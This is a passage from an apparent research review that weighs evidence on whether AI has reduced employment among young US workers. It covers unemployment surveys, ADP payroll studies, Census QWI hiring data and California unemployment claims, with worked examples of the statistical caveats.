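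Unemployment rose by similar amounts over two to three years among young graduates, here aged 22 to 27 with only a four-year degree, and young workers without such a degree. Their employment rates also followed similar paths. If AI were the main cause, graduates should have fared worse, because their jobs are more exposed to it. The Economic Policy Institute measured exposure with a score that combines six earlier measures and averages zero across occupations. Young graduates averaged 1.00, and the other young workers averaged −0.61. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) likewise points to a slowdown in summer hiring of teenagers, in parts of the economy that AI hardly affects.

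This is good evidence against AI explaining most of the weakness in young people's employment. It is weaker evidence against a smaller effect, partly because graduates and non-graduates compete for some of the same jobs. Suppose AI removes five graduate-level jobs, and the five graduates who would have had them work in cafes and shops instead. Five non-graduates then miss out on the cafe and shop jobs, so the employment rate falls only among non-graduates, even though AI replaced only graduates' work.

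If this were happening on a large scale, underemployment among graduates should have risen steeply. The Economic Policy Institute finds that it has risen only slightly in three years, so this kind of displacement could explain some of the decline among non-graduates but probably not most of it.

Education is also only a rough proxy for exposure to AI. Ozimek and Goldschlag considered only two occupations that AI might replace, but many other young people without degrees do office work. Office and administrative support employs 11.8 percent of young non-graduates and 9.9 percent of young graduates, according to the Economic Policy Institute. AI could reduce openings for both groups, and comparing them would not show this. Both groups could also have fared worse for different reasons, with AI affecting graduates and something else affecting non-graduates.

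The Economic Policy Institute also looked at which kinds of work were growing.

| Occupation group | Share of young graduates' jobs | Change in employment since 2019 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 42.1% | 9.7% | 3.1% |
| Management, business and financial | 20.7% | 19.2% | 4.9% |
| Services | 12.5% | 1.4% | 6.2% |
| Office and administrative support | 9.9% | −7.2% | 2.9% |
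| Sales | 7.9% | −10.2% | −0.4% |

The four groups that grew fastest after 2023 employ 85 percent of young graduates. Figures for office support, one of the more exposed groups, imply that it lost almost a tenth of its jobs between 2019 and 2023, then grew. The 2023 figure is an average for the year to March 2023, so most of that decline came before ChatGPT's release.

But these changes cover workers of all ages. Professional employment could grow by 3.1 percent even if firms hired fewer beginners, as long as they kept or added enough experienced staff. The groups are also very broad. Professional occupations include both nurses and programmers, so growth in one could hide a decline in the other. The table is evidence against a general collapse of office work, but it doesn't show whether entry-level hiring has fallen.

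### The graduates of summer 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the months when new graduates enter the labor market. They argue that 2026 may be the first year when enough firms used AI for an effect to be visible. Firms often respond to new technology by hiring less before they lay anyone off, so graduates looking for a first job should be affected early.

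They used individual responses to the CPS through August 2026. They defined recent graduates as people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer in school. This is a narrower group than the New York Fed's, which includes people up to age 27 and those with graduate degrees.

Unemployment among these graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so a large increase from spring to summer is normal. Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. Unemployment followed the usual pattern, rising in June and then starting to fall, and it did not spike relative to earlier years.

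They then used difference-in-differences to compare recent graduates with older graduates, which removes changes that affect everyone with a degree, and with young people without degrees, which removes changes that affect everyone in their early twenties. Unemployment did not rise significantly among recent graduates relative to either group.

Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively searching. Some may be moving to another city or taking a break after finals, while others may have given up. If 100 graduates are in the labor force and seven are unemployed, the official rate is 7 percent. Adding two who want a job but aren't searching makes it 9 out of 102, or 8.8 percent. In the actual data, the wider definition also added nearly two percentage points, but the wider rate did not rise significantly in summer 2026 either. This makes it less likely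 that the official rate missed a jump in unemployment because discouraged graduates had stopped searching.

They also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to how exposed an occupation was to AI or how easily it could be done remotely. They found some evidence of a link with remote work. They describe the study as an account of recent patterns and make no strong claims about the causes.

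Three of the four earlier summers that Fairlie and Wu use as a baseline, those of 2023, 2024 and 2025, came after ChatGPT's release. If AI had been gradually raising graduates' unemployment since 2023, the baseline would already include part of the effect. The New York Fed's series did rise over those years. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore strong evidence against a sudden jump in 2026, but much weaker evidence against a slow rise that began earlier.

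### How small an effect they could have missed

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there was no effect or that the sample was too small to detect one. The published thresholds for the whole CPS give a rough idea of how large an effect the study could have detected. In late 2025, the national unemployment rate had to change by 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points, depending on the months compared, to be statistically significant (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025).

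If the graduates in the study make up 2 percent of the labor force, their sample is 50 times smaller than the full sample. Its sampling error is then about seven times as large, because error grows with the square root of the reduction in sample size. Error is also about 1.2 times as large when unemployment is around 7 percent rather than 4.5 percent. Multiplying 0.28 by 7 and by 1.2 gives a sampling error of about 2.4 points for a comparison between two single months.

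Fairlie and Wu had more data than that because they used three months of each summer and four earlier summers. If every interview were independent, this would lower the threshold to about 1.1 points. But the CPS interviews many of the same people several months in a row, so three months contain less information than three separate samples would. Subtracting the change in a comparison group adds more error. The study's threshold was probably between one and two points, and a true rise of that size would be missed about half the time.

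An AI effect could easily be too small for the study to detect. Suppose 30 out of every 100 new graduates would normally start in highly exposed jobs, and AI removes a tenth of those openings, so three graduates need other work. If all three stay unemployed, the unemployment rate rises by three percentage points, which the study should detect. If two of them find other jobs, it rises by one point, which the study would probably miss.

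Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI is about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. This doesn't contradict the lack of a clear rise in unemployment, because many of the people who would have worked in the highly exposed occupations could be employed in less exposed ones, and so wouldn't count as unemployed.

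### Unemployment by AI exposure

Sorting people by occupation instead of education tests AI's effect more directly. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen clearly more in the most exposed group.

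The difference of 0.08 point is far too small to show that AI protects exposed workers. Anthropic's similar comparison, described earlier, could only detect differences of about one point or more.

Exposed workers also tend to start with lower unemployment, so a rise that is similar in percentage points can be proportionally larger for them. If their unemployment rate started at 2.5 percent, a rise of 0.77 percentage points would be a 31 percent increase. For a group that started at 5 percent, a rise of 0.85 points would be a 17 percent increase.

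For young people, the biggest weakness is that the CPS sorts the unemployed by their last job. A graduate who worked in a restaurant during college and is now looking for programming work is counted as an unemployed restaurant worker, which raises the unemployment rate of an occupation less exposed to AI.

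## Payroll records of young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Payroll records list people under the jobs they hold, so researchers don't have to sort jobless graduates by a previous occupation. They also cover far more young workers than a household survey. The CPS reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and its estimates for single occupations often change by 20 percent or more between months. Their study of ADP payroll records finds a large and growing employment shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs, while the ACS shows a much smaller one.

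### Following the same firms since 2021

The August 2026 version of the study follows firms that ran their payroll through ADP every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Keeping the set of firms fixed prevents a new ADP client from looking like a burst of hiring. The researchers counted full-time workers under 70. ADP staff match more than 7,000 standard job titles to occupations, and the researchers gave each occupation its exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs*. They tracked the number of workers of each age in each exposure quintile, relative to November 2022.

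| Exposure quintile | Some of the largest occupations in the ADP sample |
|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Freight and stock movers, housekeepers, home health aides |
| 2 | Nursing assistants, restaurant cooks, security guards |
| 3 | Registered nurses, retail salespeople, truck drivers |
| 4 | Sales managers, lawyers, financial analysts |
| 5 (most exposed) | Customer service representatives, accountants, software developers |

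Chief executives are the largest occupation in the fifth quintile, so a high score doesn't mean that a firm would replace the person doing the job.

The quintiles divide occupations, not workers, into fifths, so they can contain very different numbers of jobs. In a closely related ADP sample, the most exposed quintile had 38.3 percent of all jobs in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4 percent, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

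The way the researchers filled in missing job titles affects the size of the result. In their main figures, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell 12 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. If they leave the gaps unfilled, it fell 8 percent. Employment in less exposed jobs grew in both cases.

The difference may come from using workers' later job titles to fill gaps in their earlier records. A title from 2024 can fill a gap in 2022, but no later title exists yet to fill a gap in June 2026, so some recent hires drop out of the count. When the researchers filled gaps only from earlier titles, the figure was 0.93. Missing titles would also lower recent counts in less exposed jobs, so they probably distort the comparison between groups less than they distort each group's own trend.

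### How the headline figure changed

The headline figure in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues has risen from 13 to 16 to 19 percent, but the last figure was calculated differently from the first two. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline using data through July 2025, and the November 2025 version reported 16 percent using data through September. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for each firm's overall growth or decline. The 19 percent in the August 2026 version is a comparison of two growth rates without that adjustment. On that measure, the figure rose from 15 percent for July 2025 to 19 percent in the August 2026 version.

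The gap has kept growing, but no faster than before. It reached 15 percent in the 32 months after ChatGPT's release, growing by about 0.5 percentage points a month, and then grew by about 0.4 points a month over the next 11 months. AI models improved a great deal in those 11 months and more firms used them, so this pattern doesn't fit especially well with the simple idea that more AI means faster losses.

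Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran their firm-adjusted model on the new data, using the August 2025 version's rules for which firms to include. The estimated decline in the most exposed quintile shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (for small changes, a log point is close to 1 percent) and is no longer statistically significant. In the next most exposed quintile, the decline grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points and is still significant. The researchers had improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles, and they say the firm-adjusted estimates are the most sensitive to these changes.

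### Working out the 19 percent

The 19 percent compares the two most exposed quintiles with the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles, to 0.89 of its starting level, and grew by about 10 percent in the other three, to 1.10. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives about 0.81, so employment in the most exposed quintiles is about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

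Only part of this shortfall comes from a fall in the number of more exposed jobs, which declined by 11 percent. The rest comes from growth in less exposed jobs.

About 57 percent of this age group's jobs were in the exposed quintiles in November 2022. The figures below are per 100 young workers at the start of the period.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
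| More exposed jobs | 57 | 50.7 | 62.7 |
| Less exposed jobs | 43 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| All jobs | 100 | 98.0 | 110.0 |

For every 100 young workers, AI-exposed jobs lost about six and other jobs gained about four, so the age group's total employment fell by about 2 percent. A 19 percent shortfall in exposed jobs can therefore occur with almost no change in the number of young people at work. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent for workers aged 35 to 40, so young workers still fell behind.

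### The largest loss AI could explain

The last column of the table gives an upper limit on how much AI could have reduced young workers' employment in this sample. If exposed jobs had kept pace, there would be 110 jobs for every 100 in November 2022, instead of 98. The difference is 12 jobs, or about 11 percent of the 110.

This calculation assumes that AI caused the entire gap and that nobody who missed out on an exposed job took a less exposed one. The second assumption matters a lot because each person who switches counts twice in the gap, once as a missing worker in exposed jobs and once as an extra worker in less exposed jobs. The next table drops the second assumption but still assumes that, without AI, both groups would have grown at the same rate.

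| Share of displaced young workers who took less exposed jobs | Exposed jobs lost to AI | Net jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Half | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| All | 5.1 | 0 |

The payroll data are consistent with all three rows. If half of the displaced workers switched to other jobs, young workers lost 3.6 jobs per 100 to AI instead of 12. If all of them switched, AI changed which jobs young workers have but not how many. The study tracked people who changed occupation within the same firm and found no meaningful change, but it can't show what happened to people whom exposed employers never hired.

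The limit of 12 would be too low if AI also reduced employment in less exposed jobs. But it is almost certainly too high for the country as a whole. It is based on the assumption that young people's employment could have grown by 10 percent in under four years, while total US payroll employment grew by 3.1 percent. Established ADP clients can grow quickly by hiring people away from other firms, which the whole economy can't do.

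Unemployment figures also make a loss on this scale implausible. If a tenth of young workers' jobs had disappeared and the people who lost them had found no other work, unemployment should have risen sharply, unless most of them stopped looking. Recent graduates' unemployment rate rose by only 1.6 percentage points between early 2023 and early 2026, and Fairlie and Wu found no significant jump in the summer of 2026.

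Even the upper limit, a loss of 12 of every 100 jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25, would barely show in figures for all ages. That group had 7.4 percent of the jobs in the related ADP sample, so total employment would fall by less than 1 percent. Total employment in the study's sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

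### The gap shrinks with age

The study also compares growth in the most and least exposed quintiles for each age group, using a smaller set of firms that have been in the data since January 2018.

| Age | Growth in most exposed quintile minus growth in least exposed |
|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −17.9 points |
| 26 to 30 | −4.8 points |
| 31 to 34 | −1.4 points |
| 35 to 40 | +0.1 point |
| 41 to 49 | +3.1 points |
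| 50 and over | −0.9 point |

Only the youngest group's gap is statistically significant. In the larger sample of firms present since 2021, the gap for ages 26 to 30 is also significant, at 7.4 points.

Older workers in the same occupations show no gap, which is evidence against a fall in demand for what those occupations produce. If customers had stopped buying software, experienced programmers should have lost jobs too. A general slowdown in hiring could still explain the gap among young workers, because it hurts beginners most. In the ADP records, that gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more of them left.

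The pattern also matters for living arrangements, because most of the 25- to 34-year-olds in research on living with parents are at ages where the gap is small or absent. The shortfall among beginners could gradually spread to people in their late twenties if those beginners don't catch up as they get older. Someone who failed to get an exposed job at 24 in 2023 was 27 in 2026.

### Where AI replaces tasks and where it assists

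The researchers used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate replacement from assistance. The index divides Claude conversations into automation and augmentation, which the study calls complementary use. Automation includes asking Claude to format a document and taking the result, or repeatedly pasting in error messages until Claude has fixed a program. Complementary use includes working on a marketing plan over several rounds, asking for an explanation or having Claude check finished work.

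The researchers then tested whether each type of use was related to employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026. They included automation, complementary use and total use in the same calculation, so each result compares occupations that are alike on the other two measures. They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how far occupations typically are from the average.

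For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation. It was about 4 points lower for ages 26 to 30, and the difference was close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but for workers aged 41 to 49, each additional standard deviation was associated with about 2 points of extra growth. Newer Claude data, from September 2025 to April 2026, gave similar results, with growth 8 points lower instead of 10 for the youngest group.

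One would expect this if AI were replacing beginners' work, and the researchers call it their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs. It is still a correlation. The occupations with the most automated use include accountants, receptionists and office supervisors, and employment in office support was already falling before ChatGPT. Firms may be automating these jobs for the same reasons they were already cutting them. The measure covers only conversations with Claude, and Claude itself sorted them.

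The researchers also tested the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge better than tacit knowledge. They had an OpenAI model read the descriptions of 7,514 job titles and give each two scores from 1 to 10, one for how much the job relies on knowledge from formal education (codified) and one for knowledge from experience (tacit). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Among older workers, it grew faster in jobs that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

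The result for older workers remains when the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the result for young workers is no longer significant. Jobs that need codified knowledge are mostly graduate jobs, so the test can't show whether AI or some other problem in the graduate job market was responsible.

### States that use AI more

If AI is reducing young people's employment, the effect should be larger where people use AI more. The researchers sorted states into four groups by Claude use relative to the size of the labor force. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use.

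These declines cover only exposed jobs, so they could partly reflect a weak job market for all young people in those states. The study's figures for four large regions show that the size of the decline can be misleading.

| Region | Change in most exposed jobs, ages 22 to 25 | Gap between most and least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| West | −21% | −26 points |
| Northeast | −13% | −26 points |
| Midwest | −9% | −14 points |
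| South | −7% | −16 points |

Employment in exposed jobs fell much further in the West than in the Northeast, but employment in less exposed jobs grew faster in the Northeast, so the gap between the two groups was the same in both regions. States where people use Claude heavily probably also have more technology firms, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that don't would be a better test, but firms are anonymous in the ADP data, so the researchers couldn't match them to records of AI use.

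### Whether the sample represents the country

ADP's records cover millions of workers but may not be representative. Total employment at the firms the study follows grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice as fast as in the country as a whole. Firms that stay in business for the whole period tend to be the ones that grow. The study finds a similar gap between more and less AI-exposed jobs when it includes firms that enter or leave the data.

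The ADP sample also overrepresents exposed jobs. In 2022, 51 percent of men and 66 percent of women aged 22 to 25 in the sample worked in the two most exposed quintiles, compared with 34 and 41 percent in the ACS. Even if exposed jobs had fallen just as far behind nationwide, the upper limit on jobs lost would be about 8 per 100 young workers instead of 12.

The ACS suggests that young workers in the most exposed jobs have fallen less far behind than the ADP records indicate. In the ADP sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the ACS the difference was 2.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.5 points less growth in the most exposed quintile to 1.1 points more. The ACS estimate is therefore consistent with no gap, but its interval excludes the ADP figure,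 so sampling error alone can't explain the difference between the two.

The researchers checked whether the ACS and ADP data differ because they cover different workers. They removed soldiers, the self-employed, unpaid family workers and part-timers from the ACS, which left a group much like ADP's, but the gap stayed at about 2 points. Breaking the results down by industry was more informative.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ACS | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap, ACS | Gap, ADP |
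|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 22% | 34% | −21.3 points | −23.1 points |
| Goods-producing | 20% | 23% | +5.7 points | −3.7 points |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5 points | −7.4 points |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 points | −8.0 points |

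The two sources show similar declines in professional, information and financial services, where firms use AI the most. In the ACS, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs in these services fell by 8 percent in two years, and in the ADP data it fell by 6 percent. The decline in white-collar work is therefore very unlikely to be peculiar to ADP's clients.

The ACS and ADP data differ most in education, health and public administration, mainly for the jobs least exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in those jobs, such as home health aides and hospital cleaners, fell by 12 percent in the ACS but rose by 15 percent in ADP. In the sector's most exposed jobs, employment of young workers grew in both sources, by 13 percent in the ACS and 7 percent in ADP.

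Most of the difference between the ADP and ACS results is within sectors, and ADP's larger share of professional and financial firms explains only a little of it. The average of ADP's five sector gaps is 12.6 points when weighted by ADP's own industry mix and 10.9 points when weighted by the ACS mix, which is still far above the ACS figure.

### How survey weights affect the comparison

Some of the disagreement may come from the ACS. The study compares the number of workers in different years, and the 2024 change in the survey's weights can distort that comparison. Suppose 1,000 people in some type of job answer the survey each year. If each represents 100 people in 2022 but only 96 in 2024, estimated employment falls from 100,000 to 96,000.

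The new weights lowered the average weight of young workers more in the least exposed jobs than in the most exposed. The Census Bureau says the change mostly affects non-householders, people living in a home that is not in their own name, including many young adults who live with their parents. Non-householders make up 73 percent of young workers in the least exposed jobs and 62 percent in the most exposed. The larger drop in weight made growth in the least exposed jobs look weaker, and so made the gap look smaller.

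Counting respondents without weights widened the ACS gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points. It also turned a 12 percent decline in the least exposed jobs in education, health and public administration into a 5 percent increase. But unweighted counts aren't reliable either, since they also change when some groups become more or less likely to answer the survey. Even the unweighted gap is about a third of ADP's.

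The 13-point gap between the most and least exposed jobs in the ADP data is therefore a poor estimate for young Americans as a whole. A national gap of 2 to 5 points by 2024 is more plausible, although the gap in professional and financial services was probably as large as the ADP figure.

### Newer data

The ADP gap between the most and least exposed quintiles had grown to about 20 points by mid-2026. The study's ACS data stop in 2024, so they can't show whether the national gap has also grown. The Census Bureau scheduled the 2025 data for release more than two months after the study appeared. Those data could help settle the question, although changes to that year's survey call for some caution.

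*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, provides a separate check because it groups people by college major instead of occupation. It reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI.

The Stanford researchers and ADP also publish a monthly dashboard that follows the study's approach. From ChatGPT's release through April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed quintile and grew by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Over almost three and a half years, employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 18 percent relative to the least exposed, in line with the study.

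The October 21 version of the dashboard from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives separate figures for young women and men.

| Annual employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | Most exposed quintile | Least exposed quintile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, since November 2022 | −4.5% | +1.3% | −5.8 points |
| Women, past year | −5.4% | −3.6% | −1.8 points |
| Men, since November 2022 | −2.5% | +2.7% | −5.2 points |
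| Men, past year | −3.1% | +1.1% | −4.2 points |

Employment in exposed jobs has fallen faster in the past year than over the whole period, but growth in less exposed jobs has slowed even more, so the gap between them is still growing, but more slowly. Among young women, employment is now falling in the least exposed jobs too. Some of the recent weakness therefore seems to affect young workers whatever their exposure to AI. The least exposed quintile is small in this sample, so one year's figures could be misleading.

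The dashboard also shows that young women have done worse than young men at every level of exposure. About 44 percent of women aged 22 to 25 in the sample had jobs in the most exposed quintile, compared with 32 percent of men. The lab attributes most of the AI-related difference between the sexes to women being more likely to work in exposed jobs.

### What the researchers say about the cause

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the new version in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, where they call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". They think AI may be playing a meaningful role, because the gap is concentrated among the young and in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. But they point out that exposed and less exposed jobs were following different trends before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they account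 for education, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that in a February 2026 update, with the fullest set of statistical controls, the decline in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. If so, AI can't explain the whole 19 percent, which is measured from November 2022. Press coverage has been less cautious. Lichtenberg's *'It's not going away'* (Fortune, 2026) presents the finding as AI "eating entry-level work".

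ADP, which supplies the data for this research, is also a member of the Stanford lab's corporate affiliate program and sponsors a separate research project. It has the right to review the paper before publication, but only to prevent the release of confidential information. The researchers disclose all of this in the paper.

Other economists can't get the payroll records. They can download results for each occupation and ask for the code, but they can't check how much the 19 percent depends on the choice of firms or on how the researchers filled in missing job titles.

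## Government records on hiring and departures

The QWI are public, unlike the ADP records. A Census Bureau study of these data finds that industries exposed to AI began hiring fewer young people almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared. AI use at work can't easily explain a change that early, and similar gaps opened after the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

### How a young workforce shrinks

The number of young people working in an industry follows an accounting identity, a formula that is true by definition:

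*jobs next quarter = jobs now + hires − separations + people ageing in − people ageing out*

Suppose an industry employs 300 people aged 22 to 24. In one quarter it hires 60 more and 50 leave, while 15 of its younger employees turn 22 and 25 others turn 25. The total stays at 300. If the industry hires only 50, or if it hires 60 but 60 leave, the total falls to 290, so employment figures look the same in both cases.

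Reduced hiring and layoffs affect young people very differently. When employers hire less, people who already have jobs keep them, and the loss falls on those who are still studying or searching. They miss the pay, training and route to promotion that come with a first job. They are also hard to count, because payroll records don't include people an employer decided not to hire. Layoffs hurt people who have already started work, but these workers have some experience to show the next employer and may qualify for unemployment benefits.

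Employers can also leave jobs unfilled when people quit. Meng and Chen point out that this shrinks a young workforce gradually and looks the same in public statistics as a decision to stop recruiting. Employment in a narrow age band can fall quickly, though, because workers keep ageing out of it even if nobody loses a job.

### The fall in hires after ChatGPT

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used the QWI to study workers aged 22 to 24 by state and detailed industry. In the most AI-exposed fifth of state-industry combinations, hiring of these workers dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, their employment there fell by 12 percent after statistical adjustments, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker finds that the employment decline came mainly from the drop in hiring and that young workers' earnings growth slowed slightly.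 A few sectors make up most of the exposed group, but exposure is linked to weaker hiring in most of the economy.

The hiring rate, which is hires as a share of employment, had largely recovered by early 2025. The rate can recover even if the number of hires stays low, because employment shrinks. Suppose an industry has 100 young workers and hires 20 a quarter, a rate of 20 percent. If it cuts hires to 16, the rate drops to 16 percent. Over time its young workforce shrinks to 80, and the rate returns to 20 percent, although the industry still hires four fewer young workers a quarter than before.

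Meng and Chen reconstructed these figures for the year to early 2025. Compared with other industries, exposed industries hired about 18 percent fewer young people who were still there at the end of the quarter, but their hiring rate was only about 6 percent lower. Separations fell by about 15 percent because there were fewer young people to leave, while the separation rate hardly changed.

### Comparing young workers with older ones

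Meng and Chen remove any slowdown that affected everyone in exposed industries by subtracting the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. Their triple difference for late 2025 is −0.178 in logarithms, a relative fall of about 16 percent in young workers' employment in exposed industries.

By contrast, hires of young workers in exposed industries fell by only about 1 percent relative to hires of older workers from 2023 to mid-2025, after the same subtraction, a change indistinguishable from zero. Exposed industries seem to have cut hiring of both age groups by similar proportions.

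A cut like that still hurts young people more, because they change jobs more often. Suppose an industry employs 100 young workers and 100 older ones, and normally hires 25 young and 8 older workers each quarter to replace those who leave. If it cuts hiring of both groups by a fifth, it takes on 5 fewer young workers but only 1.6 fewer older ones, so young employment falls about three times as fast. A large gap in employment therefore doesn't prove that employers singled out beginners.

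Tucker has some evidence that job gains and "backfill" hires, which replace people who have left, fell abruptly for young workers when ChatGPT was released, compared with older workers in the same industries.

The CPS gives weaker support for the employment gap. Its triple difference, which compares ages 22 to 25 with ages 30 to 49, is −0.127 for July 2025 to September 2026. About two-fifths of that comes from older workers, whose employment grew faster in exposed occupations than in others. The estimate shrinks to −0.020 when every combination of occupation, state and month gets equal weight.

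Equal weighting shows what happened in a typical combination rather than to a typical worker, so a rare occupation in Wyoming counts as much as software development in California. The method also drops any combination in which the survey found no young workers, and a small survey has many of these. The small estimate is therefore not clearly better than the large one, but a finding that depends this much on the weighting is weak confirmation. In the much larger QWI, the national gap is nearly the same with equal weights (−0.162) as without them (−0.156).

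The gap shrinks with age in both sources, as it does in the ADP records. In the CPS it is −0.129 for ages 22 to 25, −0.084 for ages 26 to 29 and close to zero for ages 30 to 34, all measured against ages 35 to 49.

### Fewer hires or more departures

Whether the QWI gap comes from hires or from separations depends on how one counts people who start and leave a job within the same quarter. Suppose a company hires ten people and three of them quit before the quarter ends. One can record ten hires and three separations, or just seven hires. The company gains seven workers either way, but the first method records more hires and more separations. Meng and Chen calculated the contributions of hires and separations to the gap both ways.

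| What the calculation counts | Hires | Separations | Ageing and other differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hires and separations | −0.046 | −0.191 | +0.059 | −0.178 |
| Hires still present at quarter's end, and separations from jobs held at its start | −0.148 | −0.089 | +0.059 | −0.178 |

Separations account for most of the decline under the first method, while hires account for most of it under the second. The second method seems closer to what matters for a career, since a three-week job does little to start one. But even under that method, separations account for a sizable part of the decline. The more likely explanation is that older workers in exposed industries became less likely to leave. Young people in those industries probably didn't begin leaving more often, because their separation rate barely changed relative to that of young people elsewhere.

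The ADP records support the hiring explanation more clearly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure, a pattern known as "low hire, low fire". Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, whereas layoffs would have raised separations in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. The gap in hiring rates between these jobs opened after 2022. The researchers also found no meaningful change in how many young workers were ageing out of the group.

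Hiring and departures affect each other, though. When fewer experienced workers quit, their employers have fewer vacancies to fill, which could explain part of the fall in hiring. A general slowdown could also hit exposed jobs hardest because more of them require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation. They find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, two groups in which normal hiring rates differ less between exposed and unexposed jobs.

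Two studies used the CPS to follow individuals from month to month. In the Dallas Fed analysis *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco divided occupations into three groups by AI exposure and looked at people aged 20 to 24. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of employed people in this age group who worked in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 to 15.5 percent.

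Atkinson and Yamco found no increase in young people moving from AI-exposed jobs into unemployment. Unemployed young people also found exposed jobs about as readily as other groups found work. But among young people who entered the labor force from outside it, such as students, the share who went straight into an exposed job in their first month fell by more than three percentage points after November 2023. The share who went straight into the least exposed jobs held steady.

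This is what one would expect if employers were hiring fewer new graduates, and it helps explain why unemployment figures by occupation show so little effect. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that even if every missing young worker had become unemployed, national unemployment would have risen by only 0.1 percentage point.

Anthropic did a similar analysis for ages 22 to 25, using its measure of observed AI use. Each month, about 2 percent of young people started a new job in occupations with no observed use, and that figure stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. The average rate for those occupations since ChatGPT's release was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 had no such decline.

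Both studies depend on small numbers of people. If 2 percent of young people start a certain kind of job in a month, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 20 of them. Someone can also appear to have changed jobs if an interviewer records the same job differently in two months. Anthropic notes that young people who didn't enter exposed jobs may have stayed with their employer, taken other work or gone back to school.

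### Layoffs in California

Claims for unemployment insurance are a more direct record of layoffs. In California, people who lose a job through no fault of their own and earned enough beforehand can receive up to $450 a week for up to 26 weeks. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matched claimants' previous occupations with exposure scores.

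Researchers found no statewide surge in California unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI through May 2026. These occupations produced 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–2019, but the increase is not statistically significant. Claims from exposed occupations averaged about 49,800 a month in the three months to October 2026, 1.3 percent below the previous month's reading, according to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026).

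Some groups did worse. Monthly claims by people with a bachelor's degree from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still around 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed jobs also rose by more than 50 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the average exposure of Bay Area claimants began rising several months before ChatGPT's release, when technology companies were already cutting back after their pandemic hiring. Hyman and colleagues think the 2023 peak mostly reflects such adjustments, but that it is harder to explain that way why claims have stayed above their earlier level.

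Unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI rose by similar proportions in every age group, according to Hyman and colleagues. This is weak evidence about beginners, because young people are less likely to claim and many haven't worked long enough to qualify, including graduates who never found a first job. The California Policy Lab leaves ages 16 to 25 off its chart because their numbers are so small and erratic.

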